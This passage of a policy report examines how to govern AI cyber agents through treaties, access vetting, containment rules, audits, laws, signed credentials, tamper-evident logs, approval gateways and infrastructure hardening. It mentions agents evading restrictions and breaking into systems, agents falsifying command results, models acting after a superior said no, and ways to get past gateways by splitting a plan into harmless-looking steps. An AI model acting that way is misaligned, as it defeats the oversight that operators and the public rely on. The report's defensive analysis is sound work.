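However, nobody can yet guarantee the control that the first guardrail requires. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Independent experts could still use the guardrail as a standard to test developers against.

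Critics can also object that Britain is delaying its own legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Waiting makes some sense because most leading AI companies are based abroad. But G20 agreements are not legally binding, so Britain could wait a long time and still need a law.

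### Whether to ban autonomous cyber weapons

A treaty could go further and forbid states to build or use fully autonomous cyber weapons. Supporters can point to the nuclear non-proliferation system, which has limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar think the comparison fails. Cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and they give small states unusual leverage, so more governments have a reason to cheat. Software also spreads more easily than uranium, and a treaty between states would not stop criminals.

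A treaty on autonomous cyber weapons would be particularly hard to verify. An inspector can count missile silos, but an autonomous cyber weapon is a collection of files that a government can copy onto a drive before the inspector arrives. Finding the files would not prove a violation, because a government can use the same model and scaffolding to test its own defences. A proper inspection would also destroy the weapon's value, because rivals would learn which flaws it exploits.

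Treaties can be worth having even without good verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, but most countries have never tried to build such weapons. A ban on autonomous cyber weapons might similarly discourage most states but do little to stop the most determined ones.

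A narrower ban would be easier to check. States could agree never to release a cyber weapon that spreads by itself and that its operator can't recall. The code would turn up on victims' machines, as NotPetya's did, so inspectors would not need to search military laboratories. They could examine the code for limits on its spread and a way to shut it down. States would give up little, since a weapon they can't call off is of little use for coercion.

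This rule would apply only after a weapon had escaped, and investigators would still have to identify the attacker. US prosecutors charged Russian officers over NotPetya more than three years after its release. Even so, a clear rule would make it harder for a government to dismiss such an attack as an accident.

Dubber and Lazar also worry that a ban would make defenders complacent and lead governments to spend less on protection. That concern is a reason to fund defence alongside a ban rather than to reject one. To slow the spread of these weapons, they would prefer that governments avoid operations that could leak their tools and withhold capable models from proxy groups, which may lack the discipline to control them. They also say that researchers who build systems that can carry out a whole attack should weigh the risks before publishing them, and might share them only with trusted groups.

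These recommendations depend on restraint by the same governments that Dubber and Lazar expect to rush weapons into service. But governments have a selfish reason to be careful. A group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed, and the makers of WannaCry used one in the attack that disrupted hospitals in Britain, a close American ally.

### Access to the strongest models

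Developers can limit who gets to use a model's full hacking ability. A company would check the identity and purpose of customers who say they defend networks, then turn off some safeguards for those who pass, while still refusing the same requests from everyone else. These arrangements are mostly voluntary.

Checks of this kind would have been relevant to the Claude Code campaign, in which the attackers told Claude that they worked for security companies, because typing such a claim into a prompt would no longer be enough. A state could set up a convincing false company, but this would take time and create records for investigators.

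Restrictions also hinder legitimate defenders, as Hugging Face found when it tried to analyse the attack on its systems. A developer could avoid this by vetting likely victims in advance. Getting vetted would be easy for a well-known technology company but harder for a small water utility with one person in charge of computers.

### OpenAI's pauses and containment rules

OpenAI paused some of its work twice after incidents in 2026. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, August 2026) reports that the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluation of its most capable models, which began after a research model gained limited internet access.

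OpenAI has since adopted stricter rules, which it can change at any time. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also requires a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, and reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release.

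A stricter prohibition alone would not have stopped the July break-in, because OpenAI had already meant to keep those agents off the internet. Continual attempts to break the containment might have found the weakness before the agents did. The fast halt would have helped only if someone had decided to use it, and staff who saw the warning in June chose not to stop the test.

A developer that pauses also loses time while its competitors keep working. This makes voluntary pauses hard to sustain, especially if they become frequent, and is an argument for a rule that applies to every company.

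### The White House accord and proposals in Congress

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is the closest thing the United States has to a common rule. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

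An auditor could have asked OpenAI in June why it was continuing a test after agents had evaded its restrictions. But a company that hires its own auditor can pick a lenient one, a weakness that governments reduce in financial auditing with legal duties and penalties. Outsiders whom a company invites can still be independent, as Wijk and colleagues showed when they disputed OpenAI's explanation of its agents' motives.

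Members of Congress have made three proposals that would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
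| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Approval before release would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, because an internal research model was behind most of the activity. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of noticing it. However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and models have been improving significantly in much less time than that.

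Opponents of such laws often argue that they would slow American companies and help foreign rivals. The effect depends heavily on how many models the rules cover. A rule that applied only to the few most capable models would not affect most of the industry.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union already has binding rules in its AI Act, which applies to companies anywhere that sell AI systems in the EU. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply, including extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks.

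The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not restrict an army's cyber agent. Its duties on developers could affect a commercial model that criminals misuse. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits agents badly because its drafters assumed that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. An agent's risks can change whenever its operator gives it a new tool. Regulators could check agents in use more often, but this would take expertise that governments struggle to afford.

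### Open-weight models and China's export controls

Most measures aimed at developers depend on the developer controlling the model, and a developer loses that control once it releases the model's weights. Neither the White House accord nor OpenAI's rules cover the DeepSeek models that many attackers use with ARTEX.

Limits on the best closed models mainly give defenders a few months before open-weight models catch up. Defenders can use the stronger models to find and fix flaws in that time, but the delay helps very little if they do nothing.

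China could have more influence over open-weight models than the United States does, because many of the best ones are Chinese. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

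The controls would hardly have affected ARTEX. Its users can already download DeepSeek's models, or reach models through an interface that the draft does not cover. Licensing might let the government hold back a more dangerous model in future, and China's commerce ministry says that preventing misuse is one of its aims. But the ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. The effect of licensing depends largely on whether officials would refuse a licence for a popular open model.

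### Credentials and records

Other measures apply to the agent itself, whichever company made its model. One is an identity credential, a digital certificate that shows who operates the agent. A website or another agent could check the certificate before interacting. The operator signs the certificate with a secret key, so an impostor who copies the operator's name can't produce a valid signature.

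An agent's name is nearly useless as identification unless it is signed, because attackers can change it. Constantin reports an FBI warning that attackers may replace the labels that identify ARTEX with harmless-sounding ones, such as "authorized" or "security-scan". Signed credentials would let a service treat agents without them as suspicious, and would give a victim someone to contact when a legitimate agent goes wrong, though they would not make attackers identify themselves. Services that demanded proof of identity from everyone would shut out people with good reasons to be anonymous, such as dissidents. A service could avoid most of this harm by requiring credentials only for risky actions.

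The FBI also advises companies to replace permanent credentials for machines with temporary ones. If the exposed login keys that OpenAI's agents used in May had expired after an hour, most would probably have stopped working before an agent found them.

Activity records help investigators after an incident. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a log in which each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of earlier ones. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

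A log of this kind reveals later tampering but doesn't show that an entry was true when it was written. Agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified some command results, so an agent that kept its own log could write false entries in it. The systems that carry out the agent's commands should keep the log instead.

Governments would be reluctant to show such records to a rival. A state could instead publish only the latest fingerprint of its log each day, which reveals nothing about what its agents are doing. If an agent later caused an accident, the state could disclose the relevant entries and prove that it had not invented them afterwards. The state could still leave another agent out of the log, so the rival would have reason to remain suspicious.

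### Approval before an irreversible action

An operator can let an agent plan freely but prevent it from taking certain actions without approval. Salfeld-Nebgen compares this to medicine, where a doctor can reason however they like but needs a valid licence and a patient record to prescribe a controlled drug. Suppose a water company uses an agent to manage its pumps, and the agent wants to install new control software. Salfeld-Nebgen's system would work like this:

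1. The agent declares the action to a separate gateway. The gateway issues a unique code for the request and lists the evidence it needs, such as a passed safety test and an engineer's approval.
2. The agent collects the evidence from independent sources. Each source signs its answer, includes the code and sets an expiry time, so the agent can't forge an approval or reuse an old one.
3. The gateway checks the signatures and applies fixed rules. It refuses the request if anything is missing.
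4. If the request passes, the gateway installs the software itself or gives the agent permission for that action alone, and records the decision.

With this gateway, the agent never holds the password needed to install software, so it can't go ahead with an installation after a refusal. The gateway would have stopped the models in *Nuclear Deployed!* that launched a catastrophic action after a superior had said no. Claude Mythos 5's attempt to plant malicious code failed at a similar point, when the software's maintainer rejected the code.

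Human approval takes time, but most actions don't need it. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 50 hours a day. If 2% of the actions are irreversible, checking only those takes one hour. The operator still has to list the actions that need approval, and if the operator omits a harmful one, the agent can take it without approval.

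Salfeld-Nebgen has built a working example of the system but acknowledges that an agent could break a harmful plan into steps that each pass the checks. A compromised source could also sign false evidence. Attackers will not put a gateway in front of their own attack agents, so approval protects mainly against accidents and hijacked agents. The FBI recommends a simple version to companies, in which a person must approve payments.

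### Reporting incidents

Governments can require companies to report attacks, so that other possible victims hear about them in time. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would also toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. The bill was not yet law on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office said the government would pass it.

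The bill might not have covered an attack in late November on Britain's work and pensions department. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had made it possible. The government now plans an amendment that commits it to review whether the new rules should cover government services.

A 24-hour limit can produce hurried and inaccurate reports. A short first notice followed by a fuller account would reduce this problem. Deciding which events companies must report is harder. OpenAI could not have reported an attack it didn't know about, but a rule that covered agents escaping their restrictions, as well as confirmed harm, would have required a report before the break-in. Such a rule would also produce many reports about minor events, and the receiving agency would need enough staff to read them.

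### Protecting infrastructure

Some agents will get past every control on states, developers and operators. Dubber and Lazar therefore recommend making infrastructure harder to damage, starting with its networks. A utility can divide its network into segments, with few, strictly controlled connections between them, so that an intruder who reaches one system can't easily move to another. Stricter separation at the Mexican water utility would have left no gateway for Claude to find.

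Companies connect these networks for good reasons, such as letting engineers monitor equipment from the office. They can keep that benefit with a one-way link, which lets readings out but no commands in. Somebody would then have to drive to the plant for any repair that could have been done remotely.

**Faster patching** is a response to tools like exploit_agent, which use newly published fixes to develop attacks. Suppose attackers need one day to exploit a flaw after its fix appears. A company that installs fixes every 30 days is then exposed for about 14 days on average, while one that installs them weekly is exposed for about two and a half. But a faulty fix, or even a restart, can stop equipment that people depend on. Utilities can first patch the systems that face the internet and rely on separated networks to protect the rest until engineers have tested the fix.

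**Automated defence**, which the FBI recommends, uses software to cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, because attacks can finish before staff can respond. Dubber and Lazar also recommend software that learns what normal activity looks like in a particular plant, and decoy systems that lure an agent into isolated machines where defenders can study it. They suggest feeding an agent corrupted data to make it erratic, but this is risky because an erratic agent in a power company's network might do something worse than its operator planned.

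False alarms are a serious drawback of automated defences. If a company has 10,000 logins a day and its software wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, it locks out ten legitimate users daily. An attacker could also trigger the defences on purpose to shut a service down. Companies can limit the harm by automating only steps that staff can quickly reverse, such as suspending an account, and by not letting the software operate pumps or switches.

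**Manual and analogue backups** are for when the other defences fail. Dubber and Lazar want operators to be able to run water and energy systems locally by hand, keep essential records on paper, and restart without using the compromised network. Ukraine's grid operators relied on such fallbacks in 2015, as did English hospitals during WannaCry.

Backups such as hand-operated valves, unlike most other measures, work equally well against spies, criminals and agents that nobody can switch off. But they are expensive, and staff forget how to use them without practice. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that most of their advice on infrastructure is old and that operators often ignore it because of its cost and complexity, or because they trust their existing defences too much. They conclude that advising operators is no longer enough. Binding duties such as those in Britain's bill are one answer, but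 small utilities may need public money to meet them.
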